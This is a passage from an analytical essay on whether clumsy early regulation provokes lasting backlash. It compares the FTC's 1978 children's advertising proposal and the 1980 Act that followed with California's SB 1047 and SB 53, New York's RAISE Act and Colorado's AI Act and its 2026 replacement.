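The bill to restrict the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) provoked a backlash of its own. Consumer groups, trade unions and organisations of the elderly formed a coalition to save the agency. Nearly a hundred newspapers criticised Congress, The Washington Post among the first. After the television programme 60 Minutes covered the dispute, President Carter promised to veto any bill that would cripple the FTC. He met the negotiators on 24 April 1980, and the senators conceded many points. Congress nevertheless let the agency's funding lapse, and it shut down briefly around the beginning of May. Carter signed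 the compromise on 28 May.

### What the Act took away

These are the main restrictions in Congress's *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*.

| Subject | What Congress did | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Children's advertising | Barred any rule based on unfairness in this proceeding or a substantially similar one, and halted the proceeding until the FTC published the text of a rule | None |
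| Other advertising | Barred the FTC from starting work on new advertising rules based on unfairness | 30 September 1982 |
| All FTC rules | Gave the two houses, acting together, 90 days of session in which to veto a final rule | 30 September 1982 |
| Insurance | Allowed studies only if a majority of the House or Senate commerce committee asked for them | None |
| Product standards and certification | Barred rules under the FTC's main power over unfair or deceptive practices | None |
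| Funerals | Limited the rule to price disclosure and a short list of abuses, such as misrepresentation and forced purchases | 30 September 1982 |
| Trademarks | Barred spending on attempts to cancel a trademark because it had become the ordinary word for a product | 30 September 1982 |
| Farm cooperatives | Barred spending on investigations of conduct that was already exempt from antitrust law | 30 September 1982 |

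The last five rows of the table are the evidence for spillover, because they have no connection with children. Some of them took away less than they may appear to. The case against Sunkist survived, and the FTC could still write a funeral rule. The trademark clause mostly protected Formica, whose name the FTC had wanted to declare generic, but the FTC had already dropped that case four weeks before the Act became law.

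The Act also changed the FTC's procedures, requiring it to give early notice of new rules, analyse their costs and benefits, and keep business information confidential. Pertschuk accepted some of these changes as genuine reform, and the Carter administration had proposed several of them. Kintner, Smith and Goldston (1980), in *The Effect of the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, concluded that the Act left the agency's basic enforcement powers unchanged. They expected the agency to bring more individual cases in traditional areas and write fewer sweeping rules. It could still, for example, take a single advertiser to court over an unfair advertisement.

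### Counting the later losses

The dispute hurt the agency for years. Beales writes that after the FTC closed the children's proceeding in 1981, more than a decade passed before Congress was willing to reauthorise the agency. The delay was more a political humiliation than a loss of income, since Congress can fund an agency without reauthorising it and had done so with the FTC between 1977 and 1980.

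When the Act passed, the FTC was working on 18 sets of rules. Over the next two years it dropped four of them, sent two final rules to Congress for review and began nothing new except amendments to two existing rules. Congress allowed some uncontroversial changes to the rules on promotional games, though the review delayed them by about nine months. In May 1982 Congress vetoed a rule that would have made dealers put a sticker on each used car listing its known major defects and any warranty. The FTC had already weakened this rule twice, first by dropping compulsory inspections and then by dropping optional ones.

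GAO nevertheless found that the veto had little influence on the agency's decisions. The FTC had dropped a rule on flammable plastics because it saw no current need for one, and another on non-prescription drugs because the Food and Drug Administration had approved wording for only one category of them. But GAO examined only the effect of the veto, so its finding leaves out the general fear of Congress. One commissioner told the auditors that he had decided against supporting a new rule because of the "threat of congressional retribution in some form". GAO's draft report had attributed his decision to the congressional review, and the FTC asked for a correction. Another commissioner thought that a full docket explained the lack of new rules at least as well.

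MacLeod and colleagues list 28 major FTC rulemakings from the period. Eleven ended before 1980, and the agency issued nine of those rules and dropped two. Of the 17 that ended in 1980 or later, the agency issued four, including the used-car rule that Congress vetoed, and dropped twelve. A court struck down the other. The backlash cannot explain all of this steep fall in the share of rules issued. The easier rules probably finished first, and from 1981 a chairman appointed by Ronald Reagan ran the agency. That chairman would presumably have dropped many of the proposals even if Congress had never passed the Act.

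The funeral rule survived. The FTC had proposed it in 1975 and narrowed it in March 1979, dropping, for example, a ban on steering grieving customers towards expensive caskets. This did not stop the House from voting to kill the rule later that year. But the agency kept the most important requirement, an itemised price list, and issued the rule in 1982. Pertschuk thought it had lasted because anyone could understand it, the elderly cared about it, and funeral directors were a small industry that even the US Chamber of Commerce would not defend. Only the first of these reasons had much to do with how the rule was drafted.

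A federal appeals court struck down the veto as unconstitutional in 1982, and the Supreme Court agreed the following year. The bar on a children's advertising rule had no end date, and Westen was still citing it from the US Code in 2006, 26 years after the law passed.

However, the bar covered only one type of rule on one legal ground, and Congress later authorized other rules to protect children. Beales gives two examples. In 1992, twelve years after the bar, Congress passed a law on telephone numbers that charge the caller, and the FTC used it to set a narrower limit on children's advertising, a ban on advertising such services to children under 12. Later, under another new law, the agency required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Beales thinks these rules succeeded because they dealt with things that parents could not control.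 The rules suggest that the 1978 proposal had not discredited the whole cause of protecting children.

### How much of the fault lay in the proposal

By the time the FTC gave up, it had received more than 60,000 pages of written comments and evidence. Its staff still believed that young children could not understand advertising, but they could not find a workable remedy. If the ban on all advertising had applied only to programmes where children aged two to six made up at least half of the audience, or even 30 per cent, it would have covered just one network programme, Captain Kangaroo. Lowering the threshold to 20 per cent would have brought in 24 programmes, mostly on weekend mornings. But young children did only 13 per cent of their viewing on weekend mornings, so most of the advertising they saw would have continued. Up to 80 per cent of the audience for those 24 programmes would also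 have been older than the children the ban was meant to protect.

The ban on sugary foods had similar trouble. How much a food damages teeth depends on how much sugar it contains, how long it sticks to them, and how often people eat it. A ban based on damage to teeth might have stopped advertisements for raisins but allowed them for soft drinks. The third remedy required evidence that the advertisements shaped children's attitudes to nutrition, and the staff had no good evidence of this.

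The proposal was therefore overbroad and badly targeted, and the FTC's own staff eventually said much the same. But those faults had not made it notorious. The editorial had complained that the government was doing a parent's job, and that complaint would have applied equally to a ban that covered only six-year-olds.

Writers on the proposal disagree about how much its faults mattered. Beales, who was directing the FTC's consumer protection bureau when he wrote, described Congress's reaction as a response to "what was widely perceived as a grossly overreaching proposal" and denied that skilled lobbying alone could explain it. He was using the episode to warn against new limits on food advertising, which gave him a reason to emphasize overreach. Pertschuk blamed business power and the mood of the country. He said most of the charges against the agency were spurious, though he allowed that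 the charge of being a "national nanny" was at least arguable. He also conceded that the FTC had proposed many overbroad rules after a 1974 law gave it firm authority to regulate whole industries.

Westen's view was between the other two. He thought the proceeding ended mainly for political reasons, but also that the staff never solved the drafting problems. His main regret was that they had put all the remedies into one proceeding, which "flushed out and organized every potential opponent". I think his account is the most useful of the three for anyone drafting a law, because the FTC could easily have done this differently. A rule about sugary foods alone would have given toy makers no reason to contribute to the $16 million.

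### Whether Congress would have acted anyway

Several grievances in the Act were older than the children's proposal. The FTC had been working on funerals since August 1975 and on used cars since 1976, and it filed its complaint against Sunkist in May 1977. Kintner and colleagues describe the Act as the product of three years of wrangling over how to curb the agency, which means the argument began in 1977, before the children's proposal. Funeral directors and car dealers also had influence in nearly every congressional district. One congressman told Pertschuk that undertakers "can help you or kill you", because they join every local club and everybody knows them.

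The public mood had also changed. Inflation was high, the economy was stagnating, and complaints about excessive regulation were easy to believe. Pertschuk estimated that by late 1979 any measure labeled "regulatory reform" would have passed the House by two to one and the Senate by three to two.

Weingast and Moran argued in 1983 that changes in the congressional committees overseeing the FTC explain the reversal. In their view, the agency had been doing roughly what the committees wanted until the committees' membership changed. Pertschuk's lecture partly supports this. He recalled that death, retirement and elections had replaced the liberal majority on the Senate Commerce Committee with a more conservative one, and that he had been slow to notice. He also complained that Congress was punishing the FTC for the very projects it had spent more than a decade urging the agency to take on.

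Committee changes explain the Senate's bill better than the House's. The House Commerce Committee still had an unusually large group of consumer advocates, including the chairman of its consumer subcommittee, but the full House voted against the funeral rule. The children's proposal could also have mattered alongside the committee changes. A hostile committee needs an occasion to act and some confidence that voters will not mind, and the proposal gave it both.

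Without that proposal, Congress would probably still have restricted the FTC in some way, and the funeral directors would still have wanted their amendment. The $16 million campaign, the ridicule and the lasting bar on a children's advertising rule would have been much less likely. How much the proposal added to the other restrictions is uncertain, because nobody can know what Congress would have written without it.

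### An agency's mistake and a legislature's

Most AI rules since 2021 have come from legislatures, and the FTC was vulnerable in ways that a legislature is not. Congress controlled its budget, its powers and its legal existence. Opponents could also call its commissioners unelected bureaucrats who defied the will of the people, a charge that does not work against a state senate. When a legislature passes a poor AI law, opponents have to change the same legislators' minds, go to court, or win the next election. American states are a partial exception, because Congress could remove many unrelated state rules in one vote by broadly preempting their AI laws, much as Ford hoped to do.

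The FTC also had authority over most of the economy, so cereal makers, insurers and undertakers all had reason to oppose it together. A new AI regulator with a general power to forbid "unfair" uses of AI could unite its opponents in the same way, but a law that binds only frontier developers would not.

Legislators also usually discover opposition earlier than regulators do. A bill needs a majority to become law, and its sponsors can drop the parts that lose them votes. The FTC needed only its own commissioners' support to begin, and Pertschuk learned how few allies he had in Congress after he had made the agency's most controversial proposal.

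Congress can also preserve the aim of a rule it dislikes. When the FTC ordered strong health warnings on cigarettes in 1964, Congress replaced them with a milder warning and barred anyone else from requiring more on the packet. In the early 1980s the FTC decided that cigarette advertisements needed rotating warnings but, by Pertschuk's account, hesitated to propose them as a rule. Legislators were willing to act, and Congress required the rotating warnings itself in 1984.

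The 1980 Act is therefore good evidence that an agency with broad powers can lose some of them after an unpopular proposal, including powers unrelated to the proposal. It is much weaker evidence that legislators who pass a clumsy law will later refuse a better one, because Congress in 1980 was punishing the agency's mistake rather than reacting to its own.

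## How disputes over a bill's text became opposition to frontier safety rules in California

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. California's legislators softened the bill repeatedly before passing it that August. If bad design caused the opposition to the bill, that opposition should have shrunk as the design improved.

### The bill Wiener introduced

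The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and any model that could be expected to perform about as well on standard tests, whatever it cost to train. Since training costs keep falling, the bill would eventually have applied to small firms too.

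Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A hazardous capability was one that made any of these harms much easier to cause:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack with mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage;
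- damage on the same scale by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them;
- other threats of comparable severity.

It is hard to judge whether to clear a model that does not exist yet. The bill also let a developer clear a new model if it expected the model to perform worse than one already cleared. In both cases, the developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not clear its model had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol and follow all relevant guidance from government and industry. If an unreasonable risk of disaster remained, the developer could not start training.

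A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certifications, write guidance and charge fees. The attorney general could seek fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, or 30 per cent for later violations. A court could order the developer to delete the model after harm or an imminent threat. The bill also required AI developers and the operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform price lists, a requirement with no obvious connection to catastrophes.

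### The bill the legislature passed

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

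Developers no longer had to exclude the possibility of disaster. They had to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, to prevent their models from causing or materially enabling much the same harms as before. In practice they had to:

- publish a safety and security protocol, with trade secrets removed, and follow it;
- be able to shut down the models they controlled;
- test each model before release, and keep it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of a critical harm;
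- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The largest fines were now calculated from the cost of computing alone, and applied only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. For a model that used $100 million of computing, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also sue for damages, or ask a court to stop a violation before it did harm.

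The later version of the bill no longer contained the perjury clause, the price lists, the Frontier Model Division or the explicit power to delete a model. It assigned some of the division's work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, and created a nine-member board to approve the agency's rules on which models the law would cover. Its audit requirements were stricter, because the first version had required outside auditors only "as appropriate".

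### Objections that were true of the final text

The complaint best supported by the bill's text concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the bill would make developers liable when other people misused their models. She predicted that developers would respond by no longer releasing open models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

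The final bill limited this liability. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that other software caused without a material contribution from the model. It still required developers to take reasonable care over altered copies of their models, unless whoever altered them had crossed the fine-tuning threshold.

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of copies that others had fine-tuned. According to leaked figures that the committee thought roughly right, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one token for every 65 million in the original training. Someone else could therefore change a model's behaviour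 while staying far below the threshold that would shift responsibility away from the original developer. Reasonable care is a lower standard than a guarantee, but courts would have had to decide how much care a company owes over copies it cannot recall.

Better drafting could not have removed this objection entirely, because supporters wanted developers to think about misuse. In a letter of 23 July that otherwise criticised the bill, Anthropic (2024) argued that developers should investigate catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them. It reasoned that a court would not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on its laptop, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it, whereas a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help.

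Anthropic's main objection was that the state could punish a company for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. Nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It proposed requiring companies to publish a protocol and be honest about it, without the state judging the contents in advance. A company would share liability if its protocol fell short of best practice and this contributed to a catastrophe. Legislators moved partway towards this proposal but kept the state's power to seek a court order before any harm occurred.

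In every version, the threshold also measured a model's size rather than its danger. The committee accepted that models trained with 10^26 operations might be harmless and that smaller ones might be harmful. Its amendments let officials adjust the number of operations from 2027, while the $100 million minimum could change only with inflation or by a new law.

### Objections that the amendments had answered

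Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, sent Wiener a long list of complaints on 2 August. Some were accurate at the time. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out that company officers would have to describe uncertain future risks under penalty of perjury, so their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger and the statements would become useless. Anthropic also wanted the word "perjury" removed, and the final bill did not contain it.

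The firm also complained that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost. Legislators added the $10 million minimum, close to a figure Anthropic had suggested. The firm also objected that competitors could obtain confidential safety documents through public records requests, but the final text exempted both the protocols and the audit reports.

The fear of a "kill switch" also began with a real defect in the bill. The first version defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy of a model in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", which could be read to include copies that strangers had downloaded. By June the Assembly committee was assuring open-source developers that the requirement covered only models a developer controlled. Lofgren still wrote in August that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer could switch it off at any time. That was correct for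 models on the developer's own computers, which developers can switch off without any law, but it was no longer a fair reading for downloaded copies.

Lofgren also objected that companies would have to obey guidance that nobody had written. The first version of the bill required developers to implement all applicable guidance, but the final version required them only to consider it.

### Objections that were false

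The claim that SB 1047 would burden startups did the most to widen the dispute, because it made a bill about a few rich companies look like a threat to the whole industry. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that even young AI companies routinely had training costs above $100 million, citing several that had raised more than that from investors. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, and a company that raises that much also has to pay for staff, failed experiments and the computing that serves its customers.

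The firm also said that at least three existing models, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold counted only the computing used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. Both the June text and the final one defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with more computing than that, so it was not true that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law.

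Andreessen Horowitz's better point was that the bill would soon cover more models, because the computing used to train notable ones was growing about fourfold each year. However, the bill would still have covered only models that cost more than $100 million, adjusted for inflation. Even a new company that can spend this much on one model can afford a compliance department.

Lofgren argued more carefully that many small companies rely on open models that larger companies give away, and would suffer if the larger companies stopped. This was a prediction about what Meta and its competitors would do, which nobody could check against the bill's text, and it remained plausible after every amendment.

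### Who changed their minds

In its July letter, Anthropic attributed opposition to SB 1047 "in large part" to provisions that were not essential to the bill's safety purpose, and hoped that removing them would broaden support. The Assembly Appropriations Committee adopted many of the company's proposed amendments in mid-August. Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

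In July, Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if legislators accepted all of its changes, but it gave cautious approval after they accepted half. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now halfway between the original and the version it had asked for, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It still disliked the 72-hour reporting deadline, the checks that cloud companies would have to make on their customers, and parts of the whistleblower protections.

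Most of the others stayed where they were.

| Opponent | Main objection | Position after the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Enforcement before harm, unnecessary provisions | Benefits probably exceed costs |
| Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo | Immature science, open models, federal responsibility | Improved, but legislators should reject it |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Premature, duplicates federal work | Veto it |
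| California Chamber of Commerce | Unworkable restrictions | Opposed, and welcomed the veto |
| OpenAI | Federal government should regulate AI | Opposed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Startups, liability, open models | Opposed |

Lofgren's case is the most informative, because she put her objections in writing both before and after the amendments. On 15 August she, Anna Eshoo and six other House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom against the bill. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged that Wiener had made "great improvements" and welcomed the new requirements for public reporting, but they still opposed the bill. They argued that the science could not support it, that it addressed speculative dangers, and that this was a matter for the federal government. They also asked legislators to find ways for small firms to comply with the same requirements as large ones, although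 the bill exempted small firms.

Business groups gave similar reasons. On 22 August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it was premature and duplicated federal work. ThePrint reported that Meta thought the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI, and that OpenAI also wanted the federal government to regulate AI. No amendment to a state bill could meet that demand. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill.

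The bill also won endorsements from Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice and the progressive group Economic Security California Action. In a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25. The hostility came from organised interests and some politicians rather than from the public, as one would expect of a rule whose direct costs fall on a few companies.

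The legislature's votes also fit the theory poorly, because opposition in the Senate grew as the bill became milder. The Senate passed an early, harsher version by 32 votes to 1. In August the Assembly passed the final bill by 49 to 15, and the Senate then approved it by 29 to 9. Few people had heard of the bill at the time of the first vote, and some senators probably changed their minds because of the campaign against it, so the votes don't show that the amendments created opponents.

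So once people had taken sides, better drafting won over one important company and few others, though it might have done more at the beginning. In its August letter, Anthropic blamed much of the opposition on the bill's proponents, who had underestimated how much unnecessary burdens mattered "until very late in the process". Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, agreed that the perjury penalties and the unfamiliar language about open models had helped make the bill a target for criticism. Anthropic also warned in its letter that one of the worst outcomes for the field would be for people to associate catastrophic risk with "burdensome or illogical rules", an early form of the prediction Amodei made in his interview that November.

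### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, but in his veto message (Newsom, 2024) he rejected much of what the bill's opponents had told him. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also thought a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

His main complaint was about the size threshold. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards even to the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI capabilities were developing.

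Newsom's first reason, that the bill left out dangerous small models, conflicted with investors' complaint that it would cover harmless small companies. An amendment that satisfied him on this point would have alarmed them even more. He also wanted a different kind of law, one that regulated high-risk uses. Such rules make sense for software that screens job applicants, but a person who wants help with a biological weapon will not be using the model in a regulated setting.

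The size threshold was probably not the deciding reason for Newsom's veto. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He may have accepted a crude threshold because the duties were lighter, but that would mean his main concern was the weight of the duties. His veto message also cannot show how much the lobbying influenced him.

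The legislature could not easily have overridden the veto. An override needs two thirds of each house, and the bill's 49 votes in the Assembly were five short of that.

The dispute did not turn Newsom against AI laws in general. Dean Ball, who supported the veto, pointed out that the governor had, by his own count, signed 17 other AI bills from the same session. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball suggested breaking the bill into smaller parts and considering audits, whistleblower protection and transparency separately. He was more worried that some supporters of SB 1047 were talking about allying with unions and other critics of technology to back a much broader bill. A defeat can radicalise a rule's supporters as well as embolden its opponents, even if the rule was well written.

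### What survived in SB 53

Wiener returned in 2025 with a transparency bill, SB 53. The working group that Newsom had convened after the veto favoured disclosure, and the bill followed its approach. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed its predecessor, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
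| Models and developers | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | More than 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow a protocol that meets a duty of reasonable care | Publish and follow the developer's own framework |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of a critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
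| Shutdown | Required capability | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and advisers | Protects employees who work on the relevant safety risks |
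| Cloud companies | Must check customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | No requirement |
| Largest fines | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million for each violation |
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research | Planned, if funded | Planned, if funded |

The two most important losses are the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, a company breaks the law if it ignores its published plan, but it can mostly comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. Anthropic warned of this weakness in August 2024, saying that transparency alone would let companies adopt very weak practices and face little more than public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes.

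The lost duty partly restated existing law. Kohler and Klaus note that under California's ordinary negligence law, developers must already take reasonable care that their products do not harm others. SB 1047 would have clarified what this meant for AI and let the state act before an injury. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued in *Guide to SB 1047* that transparency was the main thing it added to existing law. If he was right, SB 53 recovered much of SB 1047's value.

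Newsom's veto of SB 1047 caused only a modest delay. If he had signed the bill in September 2024, it would have taken effect in January 2025 under California's usual rule, a year before SB 53. But its annual audits and largest fines were not due to begin until January 2026, the month SB 53 came into force. During the year without a law, Californians mainly missed out on the early publication of safety plans, which several leading developers were already publishing voluntarily. The SB 1047 provisions left out of SB 53 matter more than the delay because California still lacks them.

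Opposition to SB 53 was milder than opposition to SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and OpenAI and Meta gave it guarded praise after Newsom signed it. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed both bills. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions for startups but objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI. His firm had made the same objection to SB 1047, and it would apply to any state law on frontier developers.

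Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 also suggests that SB 1047's reputation had become worse than its text. The company praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". In August 2024, however, it had praised the amended SB 1047 for requiring flexible protocols whose details each company could decide. Anthropic may have been criticizing only the earlier drafts. Even so, people seem to have remembered SB 1047 by its worst version, which is how a design fault can do damage after legislators have removed it.

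### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act lost some of the same provisions. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025, like SB 1047, would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which became law in early 2026, replaced much of the bill with wording based on SB 53 and removed the ban.

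The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers above the revenue threshold used in SB 53 will have to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The conflict with the industry continued after the Act, and industry donors spent heavily against its sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. Illinois legislators have taken up their own frontier bill, SB 315.

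California's compromise looks more consequential because of its effect on New York. SB 53 gave Hochul a ready-made alternative to a stricter bill, and companies could argue that two states should not impose different rules. This made it harder for New York to keep the provisions that California had lost in 2024. But New York was also able to borrow from an existing law, and without SB 53 Hochul might have weakened the bill further or vetoed it.

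### Did the fight cost California a stronger law?

On one reading, the fight over SB 1047 kept California from enacting a stronger law. Both houses had passed a bill with audits, a duty of care and a power to keep dangerous models off the market, and a clear majority of the public supported it. The law enacted a year later had none of these provisions. If Wiener had begun with the August text, opponents would have had no perjury clause or price lists to attack, and fewer people might have believed the claims about startups.

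There is little evidence for this reading's assumption that Newsom would have signed the bill if the first draft had been better. His stated reasons for the veto applied to the amended bill and would have applied to any bill that selected models by size. Most of the opponents who wrote to him after the amendments objected to state regulation, to premature regulation or to liability for open models. The poor early drafts probably made the opposition larger and angrier, but California might have lost the stronger provisions even with better drafts.

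The fight may instead have made the later laws possible. In his veto message, Newsom committed to finding another approach, and the working group gave legislators one that he could accept. Anthropic said that it had endorsed SB 53 after considering the lessons of SB 1047. Companies that had spent 2024 fighting audits and liability may also have found disclosure easier to accept. Ball had proposed dividing SB 1047 into three parts, covering transparency, whistleblower protection and audits, and SB 53 included the first two.

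But California may not have needed the fight first. In July 2024 Anthropic had already proposed a law with published protocols, penalties for dishonesty and liability after a catastrophe. That law would have been stronger than SB 53, and at least one leading developer had promised to support it. Nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed it, or whether the other companies would have accepted it without first seeing a bill they disliked more.

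The first reading explains the content of the laws more convincingly, and the second better explains why Newsom signed one so soon. Neither fits the strongest form of the backlash argument, that a clumsy early proposal prevents later rules of the same kind. California adopted a frontier safety rule, proposed by the same senator, within a year of the veto. Opponents had lowered the standard it set, but they might have done so even if the earlier bill had been well drafted.

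## How Colorado's AI Act was delayed and replaced before it took effect

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, covered high-risk uses of AI, so it would have applied to ordinary businesses in many industries, whereas the disputes in California and New York were about a few rich developers. Legislators considered the bill for only four weeks. Tech Policy Press' *Colorado Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* dates its introduction to 10 April 2024, and the House passed it on 8 May. Legislators replaced the Act two years later, before any company had to comply with it.

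### What one employer would have had to do

The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) noted that SB 24-205, like the EU AI Act, applied its duties mainly to "high-risk" systems, which were those that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The law aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a characteristic such as age, race, sex or disability. Because the definition included impact, it could cover unintended results.

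Suppose a Denver company with 300 employees bought software that scores job applications. The vendor, as the developer, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, give the company the documents it needed to assess the tool, and publish a summary of the high-risk systems it sold. The company was a "deployer". According to the trade publication HR Dive, Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill* and a handout for the New Mexico Legislature, its main duties would have been to:

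- take reasonable care to protect applicants from algorithmic discrimination;
- adopt a policy and a programme for managing the tool's risks;
- complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of any modification;
- publish a statement about the AI systems it used and the information they collected;
- tell applicants before the tool helped to decide about them;
- give rejected applicants an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal;
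- tell the attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that the tool had discriminated.

A company that did all this would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so rejected applicants could not sue under it. Employers with fewer than 50 staff could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment and the public statement if they met certain conditions.

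The impact assessment was the weakest part of this design. The Denver company had not built the tool and would have depended on the vendor for most of the information it needed. If a hundred employers bought the same tool, each would have had to assess it. Separate assessments had some value, because a tool that treats one group of applicants fairly may treat another unfairly, but a thorough test by the vendor and a lighter check by each employer would have avoided much of the repetition.

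### From the governor's doubts to repeal

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill on 17 May 2024. In a letter to the legislature, quoted by Health Law Advisor, he wrote that Colorado was among the first states to try to regulate the AI industry "on such a scale". The National Law Review reported that he signed with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect. The law was due to start on 1 February 2026, so they had one full regular session to improve it.

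In spring 2025 Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator who had sponsored the law, introduced SB 25-318 to narrow it, but abandoned the bill within days for lack of agreement. An attempt in the House to postpone the law also failed. In August Polis called a special session, mainly to repair the state budget after a federal tax law had reduced Colorado's revenue. He also put the AI law on the agenda, citing its effects on businesses and on state and local governments. Talks on a fuller rewrite broke down over how to divide liability between developers and deployers, so legislators settled for SB25B-004, which moved the start date to 30 June 2026 and left the law's duties unchanged.

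Polis then convened a working group to draft a replacement. While legislators were still considering what to do, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued the state on 9 April 2026. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI mainly made two claims. It claimed that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing the company to change what Grok says to suit Colorado's views on fairness. It also claimed that the law regulated conduct outside Colorado, since it covered any company whose system affected a single resident.

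The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April with a different objection, arguing that SB 24-205 violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The law did not count it as discrimination when a company used AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department said the law therefore made companies guard against some kinds of unequal treatment while allowing others.

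On 27 April a magistrate judge barred Attorney General Phil Weiser from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Both sides had asked for the delay, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). xAI could wait to make its request until 28 days after the state adopted rules for the law or any replacement. The judge had not found any part of the law unconstitutional.

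By then two draft replacements were circulating, one from the working group and one from Rodriguez. He introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, and both houses had passed it by 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described its support as broad and bipartisan.

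The old law, SB 24-205, probably helped its replacement, SB 26-189, to pass. If legislators had failed again, business groups would have been left with a law they liked much less, with a start date seven weeks away. The court order had weakened this threat but not removed it. Without SB 24-205, the same groups could have opposed SB 26-189 and kept Colorado without any such law.

### What the replacement kept

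The final text of *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces "high-risk AI" with "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision about a person. Its main duties apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

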